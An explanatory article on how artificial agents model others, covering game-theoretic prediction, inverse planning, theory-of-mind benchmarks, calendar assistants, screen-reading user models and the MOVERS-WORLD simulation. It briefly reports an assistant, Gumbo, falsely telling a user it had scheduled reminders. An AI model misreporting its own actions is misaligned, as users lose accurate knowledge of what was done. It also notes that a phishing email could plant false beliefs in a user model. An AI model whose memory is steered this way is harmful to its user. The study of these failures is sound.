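# How artificial agents learn to predict what others will do and ask for

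## Models of other agents, requests and intentions

Agent modelling is the part of artificial intelligence concerned with predicting what other agents will do. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, a robot or a program that books meetings. The idea goes back to early game theory. In 1951 G. W. Brown described "fictitious play", in which each player counts how often the other has made each move and uses those frequencies as a forecast. Programmers of game-playing machines later modelled opponents to exploit their weaknesses, and many researchers still say "opponent modelling" even when the agents share a goal. Dialogue systems, tutoring programs and driverless cars also depend on such predictions.

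When two agents share a task, each is the other's partner, and a good prediction can save one of them from having to ask. Suppose that on several evenings a cook chops onions and then asks a helper for a clean pan. This is a request, a message that asks another agent to act, give information or join in an action. After a while, the helper has the pan ready before the cook puts down the knife. The helper is now meeting an anticipated request, one that a model predicts but the partner has not made. A correct prediction lets the cook keep working without a pause, while a wrong one leaves an unneeded pan in the way.

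### What an agent model predicts

*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018), a survey of the field, defines a model as a function that takes some portion of the observed interaction history and returns a prediction about some property of the other agent. For the helper, the history is the earlier evenings plus whatever the cook is doing now, and the prediction is that she will ask for a clean pan. A model of the form "in this situation the other agent does this" is a predictive rule, with or without a probability attached. The definition doesn't specify how the function works, so it could be a table of counts, a neural network or a detailed simulation of the cook and what she wants.

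The property can be the cook's next action (she will reach for the oil), her goal (she is making soup) or her type (she is a cook who washes up as she goes). In games, a program might label a player "aggressive" or "defensive" and then switch to a strategy that works well against that type. The helper may also want to predict how the cook will respond to him, such as whether she will take the pan if he holds it out. This requires a model that includes the helper's own action as an input. Albrecht and Stone describe 1997 work by Sen and Arora in which agents learned how often others took each action, given what they themselves did.

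A correct guess about the cook's goal stays useful for the rest of the meal, longer than the few seconds that a guess about her next action is useful. The goal is also harder to guess, because the helper can see only her actions.

### Predicting from habits and predicting from goals

One way to model another agent is to learn regularities in its behaviour directly. Fictitious play does this crudely, using a single set of action frequencies for all situations. A more capable version keeps separate frequencies for each situation. Davison and Hirsh did this for computer users in 1998, estimating the probability of each command from the command before it. The helper's rule about onions and pans likewise predicts an action from the situation.

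The difficulty is choosing which parts of the history count as "the situation". A helper who considers only the time of day will predict badly, while one who considers everything will rarely see the same situation twice and will learn very slowly. If there are ten possible actions and the situation is the last three actions, there are already a thousand situations to learn about. Behaviour cloning eases this problem by training a model, usually a neural network, on recorded situations and actions to imitate the agent that produced them. The model can then make predictions for situations missing from the record, though they are not guaranteed to be sensible.

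An agent can also predict a partner's behaviour by inferring the goals and beliefs behind it. In inverse planning, the modeller assumes that the partner acts more or less sensibly and looks for goals or beliefs that would make the observed actions sensible. This requires a planner that can work out how good every available action would be for each candidate goal. The partner is commonly assumed to take action *a* in state *s* with a probability proportional to exp(β*Q*(*s*, *a*)), where *Q* measures how well the action serves the goal and β measures how efficient the partner is. At β = 0 the partner acts at random, and when β is large it almost always takes the best action. The modeller then uses these probabilities to infer the goal from the observed actions. Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others, and to predict their behaviour from these, theory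 of mind. Inverse planning is one attempt to give a machine some of this ability.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) illustrates the contrast with a robot that has to drive across a city as fast as possible. Behaviour cloning might teach it to turn right at a junction because the expert driver did. Inverse reinforcement learning, a close relative of inverse planning, is meant to recover the expert's objective. The two methods may produce the same driving as long as the roads stay the same, but if the street on the right is closed, only a robot that has learned the objective has any basis for choosing another.

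Suppose a helper has learned the rule that a cook asks for a clean pan after chopping onions. If she is chopping onions for a salad tonight, the rule wrongly predicts that she will ask for a pan. A helper who has inferred that she wants the pan for frying, and who has seen the lettuce, would not expect that request and might fetch a bowl instead. On another night, she slices mushrooms for the first time while a dirty pan sits on the stove. The onion rule does not apply, but her goal of frying still implies that she will need a clean pan.

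*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) tests whether a model expects an agent to pursue an object or return to a place, using a design modelled on experiments with infants. In eight clips, a small shape moves across a grid to the same one of two objects, which stays in roughly the same place. Then the objects swap positions. If the shape has a habit of going to that place, it should now arrive at the other object, but if it wants the original object, it should take a new path to reach it. A model passes if it gives the new path a lower surprise score, and random guessing would pass 50 per cent of the time.

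A simple behaviour-cloning network scored 26.3 per cent, far enough below chance to show that it had learned to rely on the location. The two other networks scored about 48 per cent because in about 70 per cent of trials they predicted a move to the nearer object, whatever the shape had done before. Infants do better, anticipating actions aimed at objects and not at locations, according to a 2023 study by Stojnić and colleagues cited in *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025).

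On the same task, an inverse-planning model by Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, scored 99.7 per cent. The model had an advantage over the networks because its designers wrote in the rules of the grid by hand, including the cost of each move and how keys and locks work. They also gave it the positions of the objects directly, while the networks had to work from video frames. The result shows how well a model with a correct account of goals can perform in a world simple enough to specify by hand, but nobody has a comparable set of rules for a real kitchen.

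People act on their beliefs as well as their goals, so predicting what they will do requires estimating both. The cook will ask for a pan if she thinks none is within reach, even when one is right behind her. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, simulated pedestrians who choose among 24 destinations. Every destination is open, but some pedestrians believe that certain ones are closed and go elsewhere. The researchers trained a network to estimate each pedestrian's preferences and beliefs separately before predicting where the pedestrian was heading. One sign of a possible false belief is that a pedestrian has lately not visited a place they used to visit often. When the researchers edited the estimated beliefs to mark a place as closed, the predicted probability of that destination fell, though not in a simple way. This training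 was possible only because the simulator supplied the pedestrians' actual beliefs, which no real record of human movement includes.

Different minds can also produce the same behaviour. One cook may ask for a clean pan because she dislikes burnt bits in her onions, another because the pan on the stove is too small. They behave identically until the pan on the stove is large and dirty, when only the first cook asks. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives this problem a mathematical form. In its example, a medical program chooses between two treatments and has learned the exact effects of both. It then meets patients who also take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at a set level. The paper constructs two internal models that agree with everything observed so far, but one makes the first treatment best for the new patients and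 the other makes the second best. Observing more of the old patients would not show which model the program has. In other cases the observations do rule out some choices, so watching an agent narrows the possibilities without always leaving only one.

Models that predict from an agent's habits tend to fail when circumstances change, while models that infer its goals are complex and can still infer the wrong goal. Inferring goals also does not always give better predictions, because people often follow a script without much thought. A cook who asks for a clean pan out of habit, for example, will ask for one even when she does not need it. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about scripts and proposes predicting an agent by writing small programs that reproduce its actions.

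### Weighing rival models

A helper watching a cook can usually consider several models at once (she is making soup, she is making a salad, she is cooking for tomorrow) and divide his confidence among them. Bayesian updating is the rule for revising that confidence. Before the cook does anything, the helper assigns confidence to each model based on how plausible it seems from past evenings. After each action, he shifts confidence toward the models that made the action more likely. If she pours oil into a pan, soup becomes more likely relative to salad. If she reaches for the salt, his confidence in each model changes very little, since she would do that in any case. To predict her next move, he combines the models' predictions, giving more weight to the models he trusts more.

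The competing models can describe habits, goals or whole types of cook. Albrecht and Stone note that the method can adapt after only a few observations, provided that the true type, or something close to it, is on the list. If it is not, there may be no warning, because the method only compares the models with each other and can assign high confidence to the least bad one even when all of them are poor. For example, a helper with no model of chutney-making may become quite sure that the cook is making soup. A similar problem arises when a partner changes her habits, because the old evidence still counts. Some methods deal with this by giving recent actions more weight.

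### Watching and probing

The helper can tell the rival models apart only by seeing an action that they predict differently. If it just watches, it has to wait for one to occur. It could instead act in order to learn, for example by holding out a bowl to see whether the cook takes it.

Shu, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Agent Modeling by Learning to Probe*, had a program discover such actions itself. In the simplest of their four tasks, an agent (the demonstrator) walks from the bottom of a room to the top through the nearest gap in a wall. During training the gap is always at the left end, so a program that only watches sees one path and might infer that the demonstrator prefers the left. The probing program can remove a block from the wall, which opens a new gap and changes the demonstrator's route. Its reward at each step depends on how much its internal summary of the demonstrator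 changes, so it receives more reward for provoking behaviour that the summary does not yet capture.

Shu and colleagues then let the learned copy of the demonstrator attempt the tasks itself, in layouts absent from training. These were its success rates:

| Task | Learned probing | Random interference | Watching only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing through the wall | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Crossing a maze with doors | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
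| Joining two coloured blocks | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Sorting a list of numbers | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0 |

Probing worked better than watching in every task. In the sorting task, though, changing the numbers at random worked almost as well as learned probing, presumably because any change to the list produces a new example. Random changes achieved nothing in the maze, where the learner had to put particular doors in particular places at the right moment.

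The learner also interfered with the demonstrator, which finished fewer of its tasks within the time limit. In the maze, the learner began placing doors that forced the demonstrator to go back and forth for tools. Probing like this can reveal a lot about another agent, but it delays that agent's work. Albrecht and Stone describe methods that estimate the value of information, so that an agent probes only when what it may learn is worth the disruption. They also warn that a probe can change the behaviour it was meant to reveal.

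### Three kinds of error

When the helper fails the cook, he may have predicted wrongly, used his prediction badly, or not known something she never told him. These failures can look the same to an observer, but they need different fixes.

The simplest failure is a wrong prediction. For example, a helper might expect a cook to ask for a pan when the cook is making a salad and doesn't need one. More observation or a better model would help.

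An agent can also predict correctly what another will do and still fail to use the prediction. *Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "literal" theory of mind, the ability to predict others, from "functional" theory of mind, the ability to adapt to them, and reports a gap between the two in language models playing rock-paper-scissors. The opponent made the same move for a hundred rounds. Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023, predicted that move correctly 96.8 per cent of the time, yet its own play fell short of the best possible by 0.971 points a round, on a scale where a win scores one point and a loss scores minus one. Choosing at random falls short by about one point. If the model had played the winning answer to its own predictions, the shortfall would have been 0.048, so most of the shortfall came from not using its predictions rather than from predicting badly.

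*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models of spring 2026 in teams in a simulated house, where each agent had private information and could send few messages. On the harder half of the tasks, no model completed any task in all three attempts, although on average the models correctly answered 45 per cent of direct questions about what their partners knew. The lack of any consistent success is partly due to the design, since the task generator drew mostly on examples that current models had failed, and GPT-5.4 did complete 3.3 per cent of single attempts. On the easier half, models sometimes did better at the tasks than at the questions. Gemini-Flash completed 42.5 per cent of attempts but answered only 27.5 per cent of the questions correctly. Saying what a partner knows and acting on it seem to be separate skills, and a test of one is a poor guide to the other.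 An agent that predicts correctly and can act on its prediction must still judge whether acting unasked is worth the risk of interrupting.

The remaining error concerns intention, which is what an agent has settled on doing, rather than what it wants or has done so far. The cook may want both soup and pickles, but she intends the one she has committed to making. Suppose that halfway through chopping the onions she decides to pickle them and doesn't tell the helper. He brings a pan for the soup, because his model fitted every previous evening and nothing he could see tonight contradicted it. He needed the cook to tell him she had changed her mind. Juneja and colleagues found a related problem in their simulated house, where withheld information was one of the recurring causes of failure. They had already checked that agents could complete each task when everyone shared all the private facts.

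An intention that the cook never conveyed feels to the helper just like a wrong prediction. To tell them apart, he has to consider what he could have known at the time. If a jar and a bottle of vinegar were already on the counter, the evidence was there and his model failed to account for it. If they were still in the cupboard, a better model of the cook would at most have made him less sure about the pan.

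## Calendar Apprentice and general user models: learning one person's habits

A program that manages someone's calendar can record hundreds of similar decisions by that person and compare each of its predictions with what the person then does. In the early 1990s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built calendar assistants that learned a user's habits in this way.

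The alternatives to learning were for users to write the assistant's rules or for an engineer to build the knowledge in. Maes and Kozierok (1993), in *Learning Interface Agents*, objected that writing and updating rules asks too much of users, while an engineer's rules cannot adapt to each user or to changes in a user's habits. They expected learning to work where behaviour is repetitive but differs from person to person. If everyone handled meetings the same way, an engineer would need to write the rules only once.

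### Calendar Apprentice

Tom Mitchell and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon built Calendar Apprentice (CAP), and from June 1991 a secretary there used it to manage a faculty member's calendar. When the secretary entered a meeting, CAP suggested details such as the length, place and day. The secretary could accept each suggestion or replace it, and either choice gave CAP another example to learn from, so training it took no extra work.

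CAP stored these details along with facts that might help predict them, such as the attendees and their positions. Each night it built decision trees from recent meetings. A decision tree splits the examples by one fact at a time until most examples in each group have the same answer. To predict how long a meeting will last, a tree might separate meetings with students from the rest, and then separate meetings with one student from those with several. One path through this tree gives a rule such as "if the only attendee is a graduate student, the meeting lasts 60 minutes".

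CAP then ranked the new rules together with those from earlier nights by how well they had predicted meetings, so it could keep a good old rule until it found a better one. Mitchell, Caruana and colleagues reported in *Experience with a Learning Personal Assistant* (1994) that CAP had learned several thousand rules over about five user-years. In early tests on two details of a meeting, its rules did about as well as handwritten ones.

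### Predicting from similar cases

*A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings* (Kozierok and Maes, 1992), from MIT, described an agent that kept its examples instead of turning them into rules. For each invitation the user received, it stored 32 details of the meeting and the user's schedule, along with what the user did. When a new invitation arrived, it found the five most similar past situations and predicted the action with the most support among them.

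The agent judged similarity differently for each user. If a user's answers had mostly depended on who called the meeting, the agent gave that detail a large weight, so it treated two invitations from the same person as similar even if they were for different days. Kozierok and Maes argued that keeping the examples preserved information that a general rule would discard. Keeping them also made predictions slower, but a meeting invitation rarely needs an instant answer.

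The agent calculated its confidence in each prediction as follows:

confidence = (1 − (*d*₁/*n*₁) / (*d*₂/*n*₂)) × *n*/5

Here *d*₁ is the distance to the closest past situation in which the user took the predicted action, and *n*₁ is how many of the five closest situations had that action. *d*₂ and *n*₂ are the same measures for other actions. The total, *n*, counts only situations similar enough to the new one to be useful.

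Suppose the user accepted four of the five most similar invitations, the closest at a distance of 2, and declined the fifth, at a distance of 6. The agent predicts with a confidence of 0.92 that the user will accept. A newer agent with only two useful examples, an acceptance at a distance of 2 and a refusal at 6, would make the same prediction with a confidence of 0.27.

The user set two thresholds for this number. The agent suggested the action if the number was above the "tell-me" threshold, and acted without asking if it was above the higher "do-it" threshold. It could report those actions afterwards. With thresholds of 0.3 and 0.8, the experienced agent in the example would accept the invitation itself, while the newer one would make no suggestion. Each kind of action had its own thresholds, so a user could require more confidence before the agent did something hard to reverse, such as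 cancelling a meeting with a visitor.

Users could start by not letting the agent act at all, then delegate more as its record improved. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) supports this caution with an experiment in which 30 people judged assistants in written scenarios. Their trust fell sharply after an assistant went further than they wanted just once, even when it had done the work correctly.

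Kozierok and Maes tested their agents on several months of invented meetings for a professor, her director and six students. They based most of the characters on real people but made up the responses to the invitations. Each agent's first five predictions were essentially random. Errors then became much rarer. Most of the wrong predictions had low confidence, which is necessary for the thresholds to be useful. The researchers expected real people to be less consistent, so agents would take longer to learn their habits.

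The agents could also answer some of each other's requests without involving their users. To find a time for a group meeting, the organiser's agent asked the other agents to rate the times when everyone was free. Each agent predicted how its user would respond to an invitation for each time and turned the prediction into a rating. The organiser's agent added up the ratings, giving more weight to people the others considered important. In two trials the agents found times that everyone could accept, although one was less convenient for two people.

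### From screenshots to statements about a person

A calendar agent learns only about meetings. If a user declines every invitation this week because of a deadline, the agent may have no way to find out why. In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025), Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues tried to learn about a person from anything that appears on their screen. Their general user model, or GUM, is a growing list of statements about the user in plain English, each with a confidence score.

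The system takes screenshots while the user types or clicks. A vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text, describes what is on the screen and what the user is doing. A language model then infers a statement about the user from this description and rates the evidence for it from 1 to 10. The system converts this rating to a confidence score from 0 to 1. If a wedding invitation appears on the screen, the statement that the user has been invited to a wedding gets a confidence of 1, while the statement that the user needs to buy or rent a suit gets 0.4 because it is a guess.

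The system also searches its list for related statements and revises them to account for the new one. In one example, it has recorded with a confidence of 6 out of 10 that a user sometimes looks at ice cream recipes while writing. When the user then sends recipes to a colleague during a meeting, the system changes the statement to one that ice cream recipes regularly distract the user, and raises the confidence to 10. Contradictory evidence can lower the confidence.

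A GUM can draw conclusions about a person from little data because its language model already contains a good deal of general knowledge about people. It can connect a wedding with formal clothes without examples of several users renting suits. The 1992 agent started with almost no such knowledge, and its designers had to choose in advance which 32 details it would consider.

Shaikh and colleagues first tested the system on email. Eighteen people let a GUM read their last 200 emails and then judged a sample of its statements. They marked 76 per cent as correct, including all those with the highest confidence. Versions without the search and revision steps were about as accurate, at 73 and 74 per cent, but participants preferred the full system's statements in side-by-side comparisons. Accuracy alone is a weak test because a system could score well by writing obvious statements.

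The researchers also measured how reliable the confidence scores were, using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence in a statement and the outcome (1 if the statement is correct, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. The full system scored 0.17, compared with 0.36 for the version that could revise statements but not search for related ones. However, giving every statement a confidence of 76 per cent would have scored about 0.18. Most of the full system's error came from too little confidence in correct statements, which is safer for an assistant than too much.

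In a second study, five people ran the system on their computers for five days. They judged 79 per cent of the sampled statements correct, but the Brier score was 0.28, worse than if the system had assigned 79 per cent confidence to every statement. They also tried Gumbo, a proactive assistant that uses the statements to offer help when the likely benefit outweighs the disruption. Participants rated a quarter of its suggestions six or seven out of seven. One participant received a plan for moving house that took account of the budget, the roommate and the moving date, although half of the conversation with the roommate was not in English.

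About a fifth of the suggestions were on the right track but failed when Gumbo tried to carry them out. It told one participant that it had scheduled reminders when it had no way to do that. It also suggested things that people were already doing or had finished. All five participants knew the researchers or knew someone who did, so the study cannot show how most people would react.

Knowing something true about a person is not always enough to predict what they will do next. In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) tested next-action prediction on recordings of 20 people's phone screens, made with their permission over four weeks in 2021. For each person, they trained a model on two weeks of activity, about 9,100 actions on average, and tested it on the final week. The model had to predict the next eight actions from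 the previous 16. It could look up its own earlier reasoning about the person, such as a note that they usually divide work with colleagues by message.

A language model scored each prediction from 0 to 1, with 0.5 meaning that the actions were mostly right but some details or their order were wrong. The predictions reached that level 17.1 per cent of the time, and about 26 per cent of the time when the predicting model was most confident. Its predictions averaged 0.38, compared with 0.27 for Gemini 3.0 Flash, a general-purpose Google model, when it could look up examples of the person's past behaviour. Repetition probably helped, as Maes and Kozierok had expected. Predictions averaged 0.46 for one person who used a phone almost entirely to fill in surveys, and 0.30 for the least predictable person.

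Predicting eight actions on a phone is much harder than predicting a reply to an invitation, but these results are still too low for an assistant to act on the predictions without asking. Even a correct prediction may not show what would help the user. An assistant that learns its user puts off work every afternoon could make procrastinating easier, which the user may not want.

### Reading and correcting the model

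Each of CAP's rules was readable, but there were several thousand, and few people would want to check them all. The MIT agent explained a prediction by showing past situations that resembled the new one. If it had expected a user to decline an invitation and the user accepted, the user could tell it that it had underestimated the sender's importance, and it would raise the sender's rating slightly. Maes and Kozierok also let users teach their agents with invented examples. A user of their email agent could create a message with only the sender filled in and drag it to a folder to show where messages from that person should go.

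A GUM is easier to correct because its contents are ordinary sentences. The user can add, edit or delete statements, and can see the observations and reasoning behind them. A language model generates this reasoning, so it may sound convincing without accurately explaining why the system reached its conclusion.

Some participants in the 2025 studies did not enjoy reading about themselves. The system in the screen study stated that one person was unhappy at work and that another was struggling to fix bugs. Both marked these statements as correct, but the second found such statements judgemental. Another participant wanted to hide all statements about ability and see only the suggestions. Hiding them would be more comfortable for users, but they could not then correct the wrong ones.

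Other people can also put false information into the model. In the email study, a GUM treated a phishing message as evidence of its user's interests and assigned the resulting statement fairly high confidence. Shaikh and colleagues warn that an attacker could do this deliberately, and suggest that the system ask the user to confirm anything that seems out of character.

### When habits change

An assistant must forget quickly enough to stop predicting habits that have ended, but not so quickly that it loses habits that still hold. CAP learned its new rules from recent meetings so that they would match the user's current routine. At a university, that routine changed several times a year. CAP's accuracy fell when a new semester brought different classes and meetings, then recovered as it learned the new routine.

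The MIT agent deleted its oldest example whenever its memory was full. This treats every habit as equally likely to go out of date, but at a university a person's timetable changes more often than a general preference such as avoiding early meetings. Kozierok and Maes planned to let users tell the agent which parts of their recent behaviour would no longer be a good guide. A user who knows that a class ends on Friday could then prevent several weeks of wrong predictions.

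In a GUM, the language model gives each statement its own decay rate, α, because "the user is eating ice cream" should lose relevance much sooner than "the user is a PhD student". When the system searches its list, it multiplies each statement's relevance by exp(−2α*t*), where *t* is the statement's age in days. With α at 0.1, a statement keeps 82 per cent of its relevance after one day and 25 per cent after a week. With α at 0.6, it keeps 30 per cent after one day. If new evidence reduces a statement's confidence to zero, the system keeps it for the user to see but normally leaves it out of searches. The studies of 200 emails and five days of screen activity were too short to show how well this works when someone changes jobs or moves to another city.

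Tests of other assistants suggest that changes like these remain difficult. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) measured how often assistants relied on a short-term preference after it had expired. GPT-5.5 with written memory notes did so 25.7 per cent of the time, the best result reported for this test. Mem0, a memory system, did so 51.4 per cent of the time when it looked up stored facts by their relevance to the question, which can be high even for facts that are no longer true.

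*VitaBench 2.0* (2026) examines the same problem in one user's changing food preferences. A memory that retrieved the records most similar to the current question could not rank outdated ones lower. A summary that a language model kept rewriting represented the user's current preferences better. The revision step in a GUM is similar because it combines old and new evidence instead of giving both equal weight.

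Sometimes an assistant should expect a user's preferences to change before seeing any new behaviour. Someone who has just had a baby may no longer want dinner reservations at nine, even if they haven't said so. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests this by linking each change of preference to an event in the user's life. It includes the old preference among the possible answers to distinguish assistants that failed to update the preference from those that forgot it. People also change their minds about how an assistant should behave, for example when it should ask permission. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tested four memory systems with four language models and found that they could not reliably keep up with such changes.

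### The privacy cost of watching everything

CAP had access only to what its user entered in a calendar, while a GUM can read bank accounts, medical searches and private messages, including what other people have written to the user. One participant in the email study was surprised to find friends named in the statements, which those friends had no chance to edit or delete.

Shaikh and colleagues added a privacy check that runs before a GUM learns from an observation. A language model identifies what kind of information the observation contains, whom it concerns and who would receive it, then predicts whether the user would want the GUM to have it. The prediction is based partly on what the GUM has already inferred about the user's attitude to sharing. If the user discusses money only with a spouse, for example, the check should block a banking password. Participants still flagged 7 of 180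 statements as violations of their privacy. In the screen study, one participant had read about sensitive topics and discussed them with others, and the check treated this as a sign that the participant would not mind the system recording them. The participant wanted stricter standards and a way to inspect the check.

The researchers respond to these concerns mainly by proposing that a GUM should belong to the person it describes. They recommend running it on the user's own computer or personal servers, with open models so that private data does not have to go to an AI company. Other programs should have only controlled access, with a record of what they use. During the studies, the language models ran on the team's servers, which had powerful graphics processors, but the team expected such models to become efficient enough to run on personal devices. For the 2026 phone study, Shaikh and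 colleagues trained a smaller model on machines they managed themselves, but labeled the screenshots with Google's Gemini, through a service their university had approved for health data. They acknowledged that individuals would find it very hard to take such precautions.

Users who keep the data on their own computers also have a reason to collect more of it, because a GUM improves as it sees more. One participant in the 2025 study said, "If I didn't know you and trust you, I would never install this thing." Others stopped thinking about the recording after a day or so, and two of the five wanted to keep using the system after the study. Shaikh and colleagues recognise that this willingness to share could harm users if the data leaked. Someone who broke into the computer would find the owner's habits, worries and friends already written out in plain English.

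## MOVERS-WORLD: simulated workers that learn when to expect a request

Two agents that share physical work often have to stop and talk, and neither gets anything else done during the conversation. If one can predict what the other will ask for, or whether it will agree, they can lose less time this way. In the 1990s, Andrew Garland and Richard Alterman of Brandeis University built MOVERS-WORLD, a simulation of furniture movers in which the workers learn to make these predictions. A detailed account, *Convention in Joint Activity*, was online by March 1999, and Garland and Alterman published papers on the simulation until 2004.

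The workers move boxes from a house onto a truck. Lifters can pick up boxes. Hand-truck operators push hand-trucks (upright two-wheeled trolleys) but can't handle boxes, so an operator needs a lifter to load the hand-truck in the house and to unload it in the street. Large and extra-large boxes need two lifters to pick them up. Extra-large boxes are too unwieldy for even two lifters to carry, so they have to travel by hand-truck.

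Nobody is in charge, and the workers have no shared plan. Garland and Alterman gave each worker a private memory of its own experiences and no information about what the others could do. After each job, every worker reviews its own record, which it never shares with the others, and stores whatever might help next time.

### What a call costs

Workers talk over something like a telephone. A caller may get a busy signal or no answer. If the other worker answers, it can agree to the request, refuse it or propose something else. The caller may then repeat the request, so Garland and Alterman count between one and three requests in a single conversation.

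The simulation measures time in rounds. A round ends when every worker has finished one unit of activity, which is either a conversation or an attempt at a physical action such as lifting a box. A conversation therefore takes as long as an attempt to lift a box, and it occupies two workers.

The call may also fail to get the other worker's help. All the workers share the same overall job, but at any moment two lifters may be working on different boxes. Each worker prefers the plan it expects to achieve the most goals, and workers can disagree about which plan that is because they have had different experiences. Garland and Alterman found that when two workers have different goals at the time of a call, they agree to cooperate less than half the time.

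People who work together often coordinate without asking each other. Garland and Alterman take their list of ways to do this from the psychologist Herbert Clark. A hand-truck standing upright beside a box is a visible sign that it is ready for loading. If the operator stood it up last time, the lifters can take that as a precedent. Once everyone has done the job this way often enough, standing the hand-truck up becomes a convention. Workers in MOVERS-WORLD begin with explicit agreements and learn to rely more on precedent.

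### Learning which boxes need two lifters

A lifter wastes time if it calls for help with a box it can lift alone, or tries to lift a box alone when it needs help. A new lifter has no basis for choosing. The simulation starts it with a 50 per cent chance of success for every action, so it tries alone, because a plan without a call has fewer steps that could fail.

The lifter stores the result of each attempt in a tree that groups similar attempts by features such as the height, width and depth of the box. To judge a new box, it finds the group that fits best. In Garland and Alterman's example, the closest group for a box measuring two units in each direction contains two failed attempts, so the lifter estimates a 16.7 per cent chance of lifting it alone. The estimate would be 25 per cent after one failure, 10 per cent after three and 2.9 per cent after five. It falls quickly but doesn't reach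 zero, because an attempt can fail for reasons that the lifter has not considered.

Grouping boxes matters because the lifter will rarely meet the same box again. After failing to lift one large box, it will ask for help with another of the same size instead of first trying to lift it alone. If it has tried a box before, it combines that experience with the estimate for the group.

This kind of learning makes a lifter better at deciding whether it needs a partner, but does little to help it predict what the partner will do next. Garland and Alterman use workers that learn only in this way as the baseline in their experiments.

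### Turning a finished job into a procedure

Workers need to remember how their joint work went in order to anticipate each other. In one job that Garland and Alterman describe, an operator asks a lifter to put a medium box on the operator's hand-truck. The lifter agrees and loads the box. While the operator wheels it to the street, the lifter tries and fails to lift a large box alone, spends a round doing nothing and picks up a small box. The operator then asks the lifter to put the medium box onto the truck. The lifter puts down the small box, walks to the street, unloads the medium box from the hand-truck and loads it onto the truck.

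The lifter's record of these events has 11 entries. After the job, the lifter deletes the four that achieved nothing: the failed lift, the idle round and the two actions with the small box. It then deletes three more that its planner could easily work out again, such as walking to the street before unloading something there. Four entries remain: an agreement to get the box onto the hand-truck, the loading of the hand-truck, an agreement to get the box onto the truck, and the loading of the truck. The lifter then replaces the specific box and hand-truck with variables so that the procedure will apply to other boxes and hand-trucks.

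The lifter could not have planned this sequence at the start, when it knew nothing about hand-trucks or what operators do with them. It also learned only its own part. The operator's record of the same job, shown in *Learning Procedural Knowledge to Better Coordinate* (Garland and Alterman, 2001), consists mainly of waiting, for two rounds after the first request and four after the second. The operator turns this record into a separate procedure, with a condition that the hand-truck and the box start in the same place, so that it knows which hand-truck to use next time. According to the paper, what each agent learns reflects its own contributions to successful joint work.

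The workers store what happened rather than what they planned, so they can also keep a good result that came about by accident. In another job, two lifters pick up an extra-large box and find they can't carry it. The second lifter decides to put it down and take a small box to the truck. Meanwhile, the first has agreed to help an operator. When the second asks for help putting the box down, the first therefore proposes loading it onto the hand-truck instead. The second lifter then takes the small box to the truck while the operator wheels the extra-large one to the street, where the two lifters later unload it and put it on the truck.

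The second lifter had to plan six times during this job, and none of those plans described the whole sequence. Afterwards it could still extract one procedure for moving both boxes, because a worker looks for stretches in which it achieved several goals together, as well as for actions that served a single goal. Garland and Alterman considered this the most useful procedure lifters learned. It applies to many jobs and involves little idle time.

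A worker stores each procedure under the goals it achieves and the visible features of the setting. Two workers may store the same job differently if they were in different places when it began, or if they disagree about when it began. Garland and Alterman note that the workers may then recall incompatible plans on a later job, and may discover this only when one of them fails to do what the other expected.

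### Two ways to wait

In an ordinary WAIT step, a worker waits for another worker to do something it has agreed to do. For example, if a lifter has agreed to load the hand-truck, the hand-truck's operator stays idle until the box is on it. Garland and Alterman added two kinds of waiting that depend on memory instead of a current agreement.

WAIT-FOR-REQUEST marks a point in a procedure where the worker agreed to a request last time and now expects a similar one. The lifter in the first example would have such a step after loading the hand-truck, because the operator had asked it at that point to get the box onto the truck. The lifter anticipates this request using a predictive rule it learned from a single job.

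A worker uses WAIT-IMPLICIT in place of a request when it expects its partner to act without being asked. For example, the operator brings the hand-truck to the street and waits for a lifter to unload it, as one did before. With WAIT-FOR-REQUEST, the worker instead waits for a message it expects to receive.

The example of unloading a hand-truck in the street shows what each step changes. In one run without any learned procedure, the operator stands the hand-truck up in round 7 and calls a lifter in round 8. The lifter is busy but agrees, walks to the street, and finishes loading the box onto the truck in round 11. In another run, the lifter happens to be pursuing the same goal and reaches the street before the operator calls, so it replies that it is already working on the box. The call was unnecessary, but the operator could not have known this beforehand.

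In a run with WAIT-FOR-REQUEST, the operator stands the hand-truck up in round 10. By then the lifter has waited longer than its limit, a state labeled "frustrated" in the simulation, so in round 11 it calls the operator to say that it was expecting a request. The operator makes the request, and the box is on the truck in round 14, four rounds after the hand-truck was ready. The busy lifter in the run without learning took just as long. According to Garland and Alterman, the advantage is that the operator no longer depends on lucky timing or on finding a lifter willing to help.

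The two workers still needed a call, even though both remembered what to do. Garland and Alterman therefore added two rules for editing procedures after a job. If one worker asked another for a service, such as unloading the hand-truck, and the other agreed, the first replaces its request with WAIT-IMPLICIT. The second removes the agreement from its own procedure instead of turning it into WAIT-FOR-REQUEST, so next time it will provide the service without being asked.

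Neither rule would work well alone. If only the operator changed its procedure, it would wait for the lifter without calling, while the lifter waited for a call. Even with both rules, the agents still make requests for joint actions. Two lifters must pick up an extra-large box at the same moment, and neither can work out when to start from memories of earlier lifts.

In a run where the lifters share the operator's goal, the operator stands the hand-truck up in round 7 with an extra-large box on it and makes no call. The lifters call each other twice, once before unloading the box and once before loading it, and the box is on the truck in round 11. In a second run, where the lifters have other goals, the operator waits four rounds, during which nothing happens to the box, then calls in round 12. The lifters don't finish loading until round 17.

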